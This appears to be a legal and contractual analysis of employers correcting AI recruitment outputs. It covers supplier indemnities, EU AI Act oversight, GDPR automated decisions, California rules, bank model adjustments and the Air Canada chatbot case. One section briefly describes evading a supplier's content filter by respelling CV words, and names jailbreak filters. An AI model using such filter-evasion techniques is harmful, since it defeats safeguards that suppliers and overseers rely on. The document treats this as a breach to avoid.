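The indemnity covers only intellectual property claims, so it gives no reason to leave a false sentence in Dana Reyes's summary. It would not cover a complaint from her that "No payroll experience." was false, or that the tool discriminated against her, whether or not a recruiter had edited the text. For adverts, the trade-off is probably small. If one advert in 10,000 led to a claim that cost $100,000, cover would be worth $10 per advert on average, and a wrong closing date could easily cost more than that in lost applicants.

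Whether the employer is indemnified also depends on its plan. The output indemnity for ChatGPT plans covers "Enterprise" customers, including those on the Edu and Healthcare plans but not those on ChatGPT Business. API customers have a separate indemnity with the same six exclusions.

### What Microsoft requires before it will pay

Microsoft's Product Terms are more permissive about edits. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft defends customers against intellectual property claims about the outputs of covered products. When it extended the commitment to Azure OpenAI, its cloud service for OpenAI's models, Microsoft also promised to pay any adverse judgments. Customers may not modify, use or distribute an output in a way they know, or should know, is likely to infringe, but correcting a closing date would not break this condition.

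Its other conditions require more work. The customer must not have disabled or evaded the product's filters or other safety systems, must have sufficient rights to its inputs, and gets no cover for trademark claims over use in trade. If it can configure the product's instructions or safety systems, it must also follow Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. An employer that built its own advert writer on Azure OpenAI would have to do the following:

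- Include a standing instruction that directs the model to prevent copyright infringement.
- Test the advert writer for copied third-party content, deal with any significant copying that continues, and keep a report to give Microsoft if a claim arrives.
- Set the filter for copied text to block, and do the same with the filter for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's restrictions.

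The filter requirement applies to writing assistance and other open text generation. It might not apply to summaries of CVs, but the instruction and the test report would still be necessary.

Microsoft's filter for copied text can also annotate a match instead of blocking it, which an employer might prefer if the filter kept stopping ordinary phrases. A customer that uses this setting for text loses the cover, but one that uses it for code keeps the cover if it follows the licence that the filter cites. The same rules apply in the faster streaming mode to output that the filter flags late as copied.

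A customer that asks Microsoft to defend a claim has to prove that it met these requirements. If the employer switched the copying filter from "block" to "annotate" in March and back in April, it should expect no cover for the adverts it generated in between. It also can't write the test report after the rival has sued. Berry (2025), an analyst of Microsoft's licensing, judged that few customers would meet the conditions, but did not base this on a count. That seems too pessimistic for customers who use an ordinary Copilot, where the safety systems are fixed and the additional mitigations do not apply.

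If a customer meets the conditions, the commitment also removes the customer's duty to defend Microsoft against intellectual property claims over the output. A customer that fails them loses the cover and keeps that duty, so it might have to pay for both its own defence and Microsoft's.

Microsoft normally gives customers six months to adopt a new mitigation, but requirements for new services, features, models or use cases can apply from launch. The conditions are spread over several documents. *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, reports that in June Microsoft removed from its Product Terms the statement that the commitment covers Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. Copilot Studio is still covered, but Microsoft now sets this out only on its mitigations page. Customers who connect an outside model to Copilot Studio lose cover for that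 model's outputs, unless the model runs in Azure OpenAI and meets the conditions there. Employers should therefore save dated copies of every page their cover depends on.

### The same advert under other suppliers' terms

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which the terms-tracking site ConductAtlas dates to 17 June 2025, have a narrower exclusion for edits than OpenAI's. Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* includes an undated version of Google's clause. ConductAtlas's *Provision record* (2026) quotes Amazon's terms of 13 October 2026.

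| Supplier | Outputs with cover | Effect of an edit | Other exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outputs from paid use that follows the terms | No cover to the extent that the claim arises from the edit, or from combining the output with outside technology or content | Customer's inputs, infringement the customer should have known about, patented inventions in an output, trademark use |
| Google | Outputs of listed services that use Google's models, including versions fine-tuned for the customer | Cover only for "unmodified" outputs | Likely infringement the customer should have known about, and ignored or disabled citations, filters or instructions |
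| Amazon | Outputs of listed services | Customers should check the full exclusions in section 50.10 | Outputs generated from inputs that infringe someone's rights |

Under Anthropic's terms, the employer should still be covered for the advert, because the rival's claim arises from the copied paragraph, not the new date. It would not be covered if the HR manager had pasted in the paragraph herself. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) already contained the same exclusion.

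Google's wording is closer to OpenAI's. An advert with a new date has been modified, although the employer could argue against either supplier that the copied paragraph, taken alone, is unmodified. Courts often interpret an unclear standard term against the company that wrote it, which would help customers of both suppliers. Anthropic's terms are meant to prevent this by treating neither party as the drafter.

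Whether a service is on the supplier's indemnity list can matter more than any of these exclusions. Google Cloud's list includes generally available versions of Gemini and of its image and video models, and Google Cloud applies the indemnity to its public terms automatically. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that Amazon added AWS DevOps Agent, AWS Security Agent and Amazon Quick to its list on 20 August.

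Suppliers' indemnities usually exclude test versions. OpenAI excludes beta services from its indemnities. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* do the same, and limit Anthropic's liability for beta services to $1,000 or the customer's fees for the past 12 months, whichever is less. Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity* quotes a similar exclusion for Google's pre-release products. The employer should avoid using test versions for anything it plans to publish.

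### Getting around a safeguard

A recruiter may be allowed to override an AI output but not to bypass a filter that blocks one. OpenAI's agreement forbids customers to bypass its protective measures or safety mitigations. Microsoft forbids them to intentionally evade restrictions in the system prompt, or to work around technical limits on how they use a service.

Suppose a supplier's filter blocks the CV of someone who campaigned for disabled workers. The recruiter can read the CV herself and invite the applicant, because neither step interferes with the service. She could also change the filter's threshold if the supplier provides that setting. But if she respelled words in the CV so that the filter no longer recognised them, the supplier could reasonably call this a bypass.

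Ordinary record-keeping can break a contract too. If the recruitment tool had no export button, the employer might write a program to copy every score from the results page. Microsoft bans scraping, and OpenAI bans extracting data in ways its services don't permit. A recruitment supplier may well have a similar rule. Recalibration, audits and tests of new model versions all need those scores, so a missing export can block several corrections.

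An employer would take a greater legal risk by training its own model to reproduce the recruitment tool's scores. Anthropic prohibits customers from duplicating its services, and Microsoft prohibits them from using its services to replicate product functionality. Submitting old CVs and comparing the scores is much harder to describe as copying or reverse engineering, but a buyer would be safer getting written permission for such tests.

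Under OpenAI's agreement, a customer that breaches these restrictions risks more than suspension. It can also be liable for indirect losses such as lost profits, which neither party normally owes the other. It must also indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to the breach, and the contract's general limit on liability doesn't apply to that duty. ConductAtlas (2026) reports that in October Google Cloud extended its use restrictions to "AI Agents" and added breaches involving them to its indemnification clause.

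### Training a filter or corrector on outputs

The employer's best training data for a corrector model would be the tool's old summaries with the recruiters' corrections. The employer may own those summaries and still not be allowed to train on them. OpenAI bans customers from using outputs to develop models that compete with its products and services, unless a "Permitted Exception" in the agreement applies.

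OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) listed two exceptions. Customers could train models primarily intended to categorise, classify or organise data, as long as they did not distribute these models or offer them commercially to third parties. They could also fine-tune OpenAI's own models, though this right will be of little use once OpenAI withdraws self-serve fine-tuning. Customers on the current agreement should check that it still includes the exception for classifiers.

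Under the 2023 wording, the employer could train a classifier to flag doubtful summaries and use it internally. If it sold the classifier to other employers, it would lose the exception, and OpenAI could object if the classifier competed with its products. The exception would not cover a corrector that rewrites summaries, because that is not a classifier. The employer would have to argue that a small program for fixing payroll summaries does not compete with a general-purpose writing service. That argument seems right, but the wording does not expressly permit the corrector.

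Anthropic similarly bans customers from accessing its services to train competing models without its express approval, though separate terms allow training through its own fine-tuning services. Microsoft bans customers from generating outputs for the express purpose of creating synthetic training data for models with substantially similar functionality to a Microsoft AI service, unless the terms for a particular service allow it. The employer generated its summaries to help recruiters, which should help its position if it later uses them for training. Microsoft also lets customers feed outputs into "dynamic" AI models, so the ban should not prevent a corrector from reading and rewriting each summary as it arrives.

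Whether a customer's tool counts as a competing product depends on which supplier's terms apply. A Platt curve for recalibrating scores does not compete with OpenAI. But the recruitment supplier sells applicant scores, so if its contract bans competing products, it could object to an employer turning a subgroup patch into its own scoring tool, even though OpenAI would have no reason to.

### Who has to check the output

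Suppliers make their customers responsible for checking outputs. OpenAI's agreement makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating whether outputs are accurate and appropriate for the customer's use. Anthropic's customers must decide where human review is appropriate before they use or share outputs. They must also warn their users to check factual claims independently. OpenAI's service terms make customers responsible for what agents do and for oversight that suits the task.

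Some terms require more than checking. An older version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* forbids applications from making decisions without appropriate human oversight if the decisions could have a consequential impact on someone's employment opportunities. Automatically rejecting everyone who scores below 60 would be hard to reconcile with that rule. Microsoft has since adopted a broader code. SAMexpert reports that since June 2026 the new code has applied to every model that customers deploy through Foundry, including other companies' models.

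These duties conflict with the indemnities. The employer has to check its adverts for mistakes, but under OpenAI's literal wording it loses cover if it fixes one by hand. It can still reject a bad advert and ask for another without modifying anything, but that is a clumsy way to correct a closing date.

If a mistake gets through, the employer will recover little from a supplier on these terms. OpenAI does not promise that outputs will be accurate, and Anthropic provides them "as is". Both generally limit their liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. An employer that paid $20,000 and lost $200,000 could recover at most a tenth of its loss, and only if it proved that the supplier had breached the contract. (The law can make the employer responsible to applicants whatever the contract provides.)

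### Whether corrections train later models

When a recruiter corrects "No payroll experience" to show six years of payroll work, her correction could help the supplier improve its model, but the standard business terms restrict this use. OpenAI does not use customers' content to develop or improve its services unless they explicitly agree, and Anthropic is not permitted to train on customers' content. Microsoft does not train foundation models, the large general models behind its services, on customers' data without documented instructions.

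Different terms apply to feedback. OpenAI may use any feedback that a customer provides without restriction or payment, and Anthropic may use feedback about its services without any obligation to the customer. A correction that stays in the employer's own files does not reach the supplier and is not feedback. But if the recruiter clicks a "report a mistake" button and pastes in the correct sentence with the CV, the pasted text might count as content, feedback or both. The employer should settle this in the contract, especially because the CV contains Reyes's personal data.

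Customers can also choose to let Anthropic train models on their data by switching on the setting for its Development Partner Program, which is described in its Service Specific Terms. The employer should therefore check who can change that setting.

Suppliers may keep data without training on it. Anthropic can retain and review inputs and outputs for models it designates as "Covered Models", even if a customer has a zero-retention agreement. According to ConductAtlas, Amazon changed its terms in June 2026 so that Bedrock stores inputs and outputs for identified models for up to 30 days, solely to detect abuse.

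The recruitment supplier's own terms matter most, because the supplier can see the corrections and may train its own models. The employer might want the supplier to learn from this case, since every applicant who writes "wage administration" would benefit. The employer could report that the tool fails to recognise the phrase as payroll work, without sending Reyes's CV or name.

### Clauses to ask for

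Large buyers can treat standard terms as a starting point for negotiation, and some variants already exist. A version of Anthropic's terms for US government customers who buy through the reseller Carahsoft fixes the service-specific terms when the order begins. By contrast, changes to Anthropic's ordinary terms can take effect 30 days after it posts them. OpenAI's agreement includes the output indemnity as it stood when the customer signed, and OpenAI may not materially reduce it without the customer's written consent. These variants limit later changes but do not remove the exclusions for edited outputs.

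The employer's negotiation with the recruitment supplier could cover these points:

| Subject | What the contract should provide | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | The numerical score for every applicant, and an explanation of whether it represents a probability | New cut-offs and recalibration |
| Override | A way to reject a score or rewrite a summary that also updates rankings, emails and connected systems | A correction that reaches every copy |
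| Logs | An export of raw outputs, corrections, reasons, times and model versions, in a format that other software can read | Audits, and tests after a change of model |
| Testing and training | Permission to resubmit old CVs and to train internal filters and correctors on the outputs | Corrections that would otherwise risk a breach |
| Recorded corrections | No training on them without consent, even if a recruiter submits them as feedback | Control over applicants' data |
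| Edited outputs | An indemnity that continues after ordinary corrections | Editing without loss of cover |

The contract should also require notice before the supplier changes the model version. The employer should test each right before signing. For example, it could ask the supplier to override a score of 41 in a demonstration, then check whether the system still automatically rejects the sample applicant.

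The EU's model contractual clauses for AI procurement are a useful template for the rights to an override and to logs. They are voluntary and written for public bodies, but a private employer can borrow from them. The version for high-risk systems follows the requirements of the EU's AI Act, so it covers automatic logs and people's ability to disregard, override or reverse an output. The clauses are meant to accompany a main contract, which has to settle commercial matters such as price and liability, so the employer would need to add its own wording on edited outputs.

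Anthropic's phrase "to the extent" is a good model for that wording because it ties the exclusion to the cause of the claim. The employer could propose, "An edit ends the indemnity only to the extent that the edit caused the infringement." The recruitment supplier may resist if its own model supplier offers less cover, since it would have to pay the difference itself. The two could compromise on a list of edits that never affect cover, such as corrections to dates, names, salaries and other facts, and a right to use other companies' filters and job boards.

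## What does the law require, and who answers for the corrected output?

A contract can divide a loss between the employer and the recruitment supplier, but it can't remove the duties either owes to applicants and regulators. The EU's AI Act will require the supplier to make overrides possible and the employer to appoint people who can carry them out. Privacy rules in the EU and California restrict or regulate decisions that no person really makes, so whether they apply can depend on how well a recruiter reviews the AI's score.

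### The power to override

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, involving a human, such as a recruiter, does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

Article 14 requires the supplier, which the Act calls the provider, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee the system must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

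- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when something goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- intervene, or stop it safely

The supplier can build these measures into the tool or specify measures for the employer to carry out, so the Act doesn't necessarily require a button for changing Dana Reyes's score of 41. A recruiter who can invite Reyes despite her score can disregard it. But if the tool emailed a rejection to everyone below 60 as soon as it scored them, nobody could disregard a score in time. The supplier would then struggle to show that it had met Article 14 unless the employer could hold the emails back.

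Article 14 gives the employer's staff the power to override the AI's outputs. Reyes can't use the article to demand an override, and it does not require the staff's overrides to be right.

These duties do not yet bind recruitment tools. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation entered into force six days earlier. The National Law Review reports that the amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

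One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A supplier that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by then, and it covers quality management. An employer should therefore ask a supplier that already advertises its tool as "AI Act compliant" what it tested the tool against.

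### The employer's own duties

The employer is a "deployer" under the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. A recruiter who needs her manager's permission to reject a score may lack authority, and one who has 20 seconds per CV arguably lacks support. The article sets no minimum for either and doesn't expressly require the employer to measure how many mistakes its recruiters catch.

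Article 26, as it stood in May 2026 before the amendments took effect, also requires the employer to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them, and to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. The logs would probably contain the 41, but not the recruiter's reason for rejecting it if she recorded that in the employer's own software, so the employer should keep both records.

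If the employer has reason to think that the tool may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the supplier and the authorities and stop using the tool. Overriding individual scores does not fulfil this duty. For example, the tool might misread "wage administration", a literal translation of *loonadministratie*, the Dutch term for payroll administration. If this mistake mainly affected people who had worked in the Netherlands, a recruiter could help only the applicants whose CVs she opened. One misread CV would hardly justify a report to the authorities, but a pattern that disadvantaged this group might.

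### When a correction makes the employer the provider

A customer can become the provider of a tool it did not build. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens if the customer puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a "substantial modification" to one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) describes a provider's duties, which include managing the product's risks, writing detailed technical documentation, assessing whether the product meets the Act's requirements, and registering it in an EU database.

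An employer would find it hard to document a model it can't inspect. The original supplier would have to help, and the 2026 amendments require it to provide, where relevant, technical documentation, details of known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. A supplier can avoid this duty by specifying that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. That exception does not seem to apply to a recruitment tool, which was already high-risk when the supplier sold it.

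The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a substantial modification as a change that meets two conditions. The supplier must not have foreseen or planned the change in its initial conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, applies this test to a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job candidates. If the retailer starts using it to choose staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds video analysis, Schnurr thinks the changes are likely to qualify. He leaves open a case much closer to the employer's, in which the HR department changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off on the supplier's settings page. These adjustments may change the risks even though they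 leave the code and training data the same.

The employer could argue that its own filter or score adjustment does not change the AI system. Reyes's CV still gets a 41, and the filter or Platt curve runs on the employer's computers. Article 14 provides for people to reverse outputs, so the Act can hardly treat every reversal as a new product. The Commission's 2022 Blue Guide on product rules also supports the employer. Schnurr explains that it treats a modified product as new only if, among other conditions, the nature of the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. Deleting insults from summaries should do neither. Data Protection Report considers that substantial modification is not generally an option for off-the-shelf tools with a specific function.

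A regulator could reply that the whole arrangement affects the applicant, wherever each part runs. Under the draft guidelines that Mondaq describes, several AI systems count as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. This rule determines whether a system is high-risk, not whether someone has modified it, but the same reasoning could treat the employer's corrector model and the supplier's tool as one system. The European Commission's *Recital 128* is also broad, covering any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a change of software architecture.

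Corrections can also increase the risk. Schnurr lists reconfigured output filters among the changes that may alter a system's risk profile, and says guidance should consider bias, among other things. In the Canadian student study described earlier, recalibrating separately for two groups widened the gap between them in one kind of error. If an employer did this with applicants, a regulator would have a good argument that the recalibration had affected compliance.

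No official guidance had settled the point when Schnurr wrote in June 2026, and the Commission's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines. On the arguments so far, these answers seem the most plausible:

| What the employer does | Substantial modification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects Reyes's score | No | Article 14 expects it |
| Lowers the cut-off on the supplier's settings page | Probably not | The supplier should have planned for its own setting |
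| Deletes insults from summaries | Probably not | It should reduce a risk without creating another |
| Fits one Platt curve to everyone's scores | Unclear | The order stays the same, but different people may pass a fixed cut-off |
| Has a corrector model rewrite every summary | Unclear | A second AI system now shapes what recruiters read |
| Recalibrates each group separately | Quite likely, unless the supplier planned for it | It can change which groups suffer most from errors |
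| Scores its own staff for promotion | Likely | The tool has a new purpose |

The supplier's conformity assessment could matter more than the correction itself in determining whether an employer becomes a provider. If two employers made the same change to different tools, only one might become a provider, because the other's supplier had planned for the change in its assessment. Schnurr points out that suppliers can choose how broadly to define this assessment. The employer should therefore ask its supplier to cover a range of cut-offs, recalibration and external filters, and to list them in the instructions. This will be easier before the supplier has finished its assessment.

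Schnurr wants the rule to exclude routine changes, perhaps with a periodic check on whether many small changes have added up to a large one. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Microsoft and Apple, which might prefer a narrow rule. But he is right about his main reason, which is that customers will hesitate to correct a system if any improvement could give them a provider's duties.

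An employer that builds its own CV screener on a general-purpose model is the provider, because it has given the system a high-risk purpose. Schnurr finds the position less clear when HR staff merely ask a general assistant to summarise CVs.

### When the score is already the decision

The GDPR already applies to the recruitment tool. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's introduction gives recruitment without human intervention as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

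In the SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), the EU's highest court made it much harder for an employer to avoid Article 22 by having a recruiter approve each rejection. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA had given it negative information about her. SCHUFA gave her the score but cited trade secrecy when she asked how it had weighed the factors. It also argued that its business partners made the actual decisions.

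The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. If only the lender's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score under the rules for automated decisions, and the lender could not explain it because it lacked the information. The CJEU closed the gap by treating the calculation of the score as an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's concern that companies could otherwise get around Article 22. The judgment relied on how lenders behaved, and Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes its finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

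If recruiters open 500 files with scores below 60 and reject 498 of the applicants, the employer therefore has a problem even though a person clicked "reject" every time. The court did not set a percentage, and a high rate of agreement does not prove that the review was nominal, since the tool may have been right about nearly all of those applicants. The employer needs records showing that recruiters read the CVs and reached their own views, especially because many reviewers follow recommendations too readily.

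Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected, such as Reyes, never invokes it. The employer that emails a rejection on Monday and has a recruiter read the CV on Wednesday therefore needs one of the three exceptions when it sends the email, because the email is already an automated decision. The later review may provide the human intervention that two of the exceptions require, but it does not create an exception. The employer would also find it hard to argue that automatic rejection was necessary for a contract if its recruiters could have read the CVs first.

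The judgment extends responsibility to the company that produces the score. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, concludes that the credit agency, and not just the lender, must comply with Article 22. This may not apply to every recruitment supplier. SCHUFA was itself legally responsible for the personal data it processed, whereas a supplier that scores CVs only on the employer's instructions may leave that responsibility with the employer. Reyes would then ask the employer for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the employer would have to get it from the supplier, which is a good reason to put a duty to explain scores in the contract.

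### What California counts as human involvement

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology define human involvement more precisely. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including hiring, must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply if a business uses the output to decide without human involvement, and a person counts as involved only if they do three things:

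- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

A recruiter who sees only "41" and "No payroll experience" therefore does not count, even if she thinks hard about both, because the CV is relevant and she hasn't read it.

The Californian and European tests can give different results. A recruiter who reads every CV carefully and agrees with the tool 99% of the time passes California's test, but under SCHUFA her employer would have to explain why low scores nearly always end in rejection. A recruiter who overrides every fifth score without opening a CV follows the tool less closely, but he fails California's test because he has not analysed anything.

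Failing it does not make the tool illegal in California. The employer must generally give applicants notice, access to information about the decision and a way to opt out. For hiring, it can refuse the opt-out if it uses the tool only to assess people's ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. If the tool repeatedly misreads payroll experience, that would make it harder for the employer to argue that it works for a payroll post.

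A separate California bill, SB 947, would ban employers from relying solely on automated systems to dismiss or discipline workers, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). The Legislature passed it in 2026 and sent it to Governor Newsom, and it would take effect on 1 July 2027 if he signed it. Employers would need to check whether he did, because he vetoed a similar bill in 2025. Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings and 90-Day Notice* reports that he had objected to a requirement to warn workers before using such systems, and that SB 947 would instead require notice afterwards.

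The bill would require more of a reviewer than the privacy rules do. According to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), a person would have to review and corroborate any decision for which an automated system was the primary evaluator. PYMNTS described an earlier version in which the supporting evidence could include managers' evaluations or interviews with witnesses. Under a rule like that, a manager who found the tool's summary convincing would still have to find her own evidence before dismissing someone.

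Neither the ban nor the duty to corroborate would help Reyes, since the employer never hired her. They would apply if the employer later used the tool to decide which payroll staff to dismiss.

### How banks adjust a model's output

Banks have long corrected models from outside, because a model fitted to past data can miss something that the bank's staff already know. Suppose a bank has lent £100 million in one region. Its model predicts that 2% of the loans, by value, will default, and the bank expects to lose 40% of the value of each. The expected loss is

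0.02 × 0.40 × £100 million = £800,000

The region's largest employer has just announced that it will close, which the model can't take into account. The bank's economists estimate a default rate of 3%, which gives an expected loss of £1.2 million. The bank doesn't change the model but adds £400,000 to the model's result of £800,000. UK regulators call this a post-model adjustment.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, issued supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. Its definition of post-model adjustments covers overlays, overrides and any other change to a model's output that accounts for risks the model does not adequately reflect. The statement applies to banks and building societies that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The regulator expects these firms to have a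 consistent firm-wide process for adjustments, document their reasons, and arrange independent review.

SS1/23 also covers models from suppliers. A bank should satisfy itself that the supplier has validated the model to the bank's own standard, and should monitor how well the model works for the bank's purposes. The bank therefore can't excuse a bad result by saying it couldn't see inside the model. It can restrict its use of the model, adjust the output, or stop using the model.

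The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve letter that had been the main American text for 15 years, on 17 April, so a supplier or consultant who still presents SR 11-7 as current guidance is out of date. SR 11-7 advised banks to track overrides and analyse how well they worked. It treated a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved results, as a sign that the model probably needed revision.

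Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* reports that the new guidance keeps the core of the old framework and still covers third-party models. It is less demanding in other ways:

- The Federal Reserve expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.
- Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes another regulator's statement that the guidance sets no enforceable standards.
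- Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* explains that it excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models.

The guidance therefore covers a credit score from a conventional model but not a language model's summary of the same borrower. Banks still can't ignore bad summaries. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* notes that supervisors can criticise poor risk management that they link to unsafe practices or breaches of the law, and that they plan to ask for information on generative and agentic AI.

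The old advice on overrides is no longer official, but it is still sensible. If recruiters keep correcting "wage administration" and their corrections keep proving right, the employer has evidence that the tool needs fixing. The employer could also adopt a habit suggested by banking rules and give each standing correction an owner, a written reason and a review date, so that a temporary fix doesn't stay in place for years after everyone has forgotten why it exists.

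### The answer that Air Canada did not correct

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the correct rule: Air Canada did not grant the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused his application.

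In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay CA$812.02, including CA$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it was not responsible for information from its chatbot, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

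Air Canada also pointed to the page with the correct information. The tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't. An organisation therefore can't count on a correct statement elsewhere to excuse a wrong answer.

The tribunal did not need to find out who had built the chatbot or whether Air Canada could change the model inside it. The small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault. Air Canada chose to offer the chatbot to customers, and it could have given the chatbot the correct rule with each question, blocked its answers about bereavement fares or removed it.

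For the employer, the closest parallel is a chatbot on its careers page that gives applicants the wrong closing date. If someone misses the deadline as a result, the correct date in the advert may not protect the employer, although the applicant would still have to prove a loss. Reyes, by contrast, never saw the false sentence in her summary, so she did not rely on it. She would more likely claim under discrimination law, or under the GDPR's rules on accuracy and automated decisions.

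An organisation is in a worse position once it knows about a mistake. When Moffatt complained, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund. An employer that learns of a wrong closing date should correct the chatbot's answer the same day and reopen applications for anyone who relied on it. If the employer's own corrector model introduced the wrong date, it can't blame the chatbot's supplier. Even if the supplier was at fault, standard terms like those described earlier would limit what the employer could recover.
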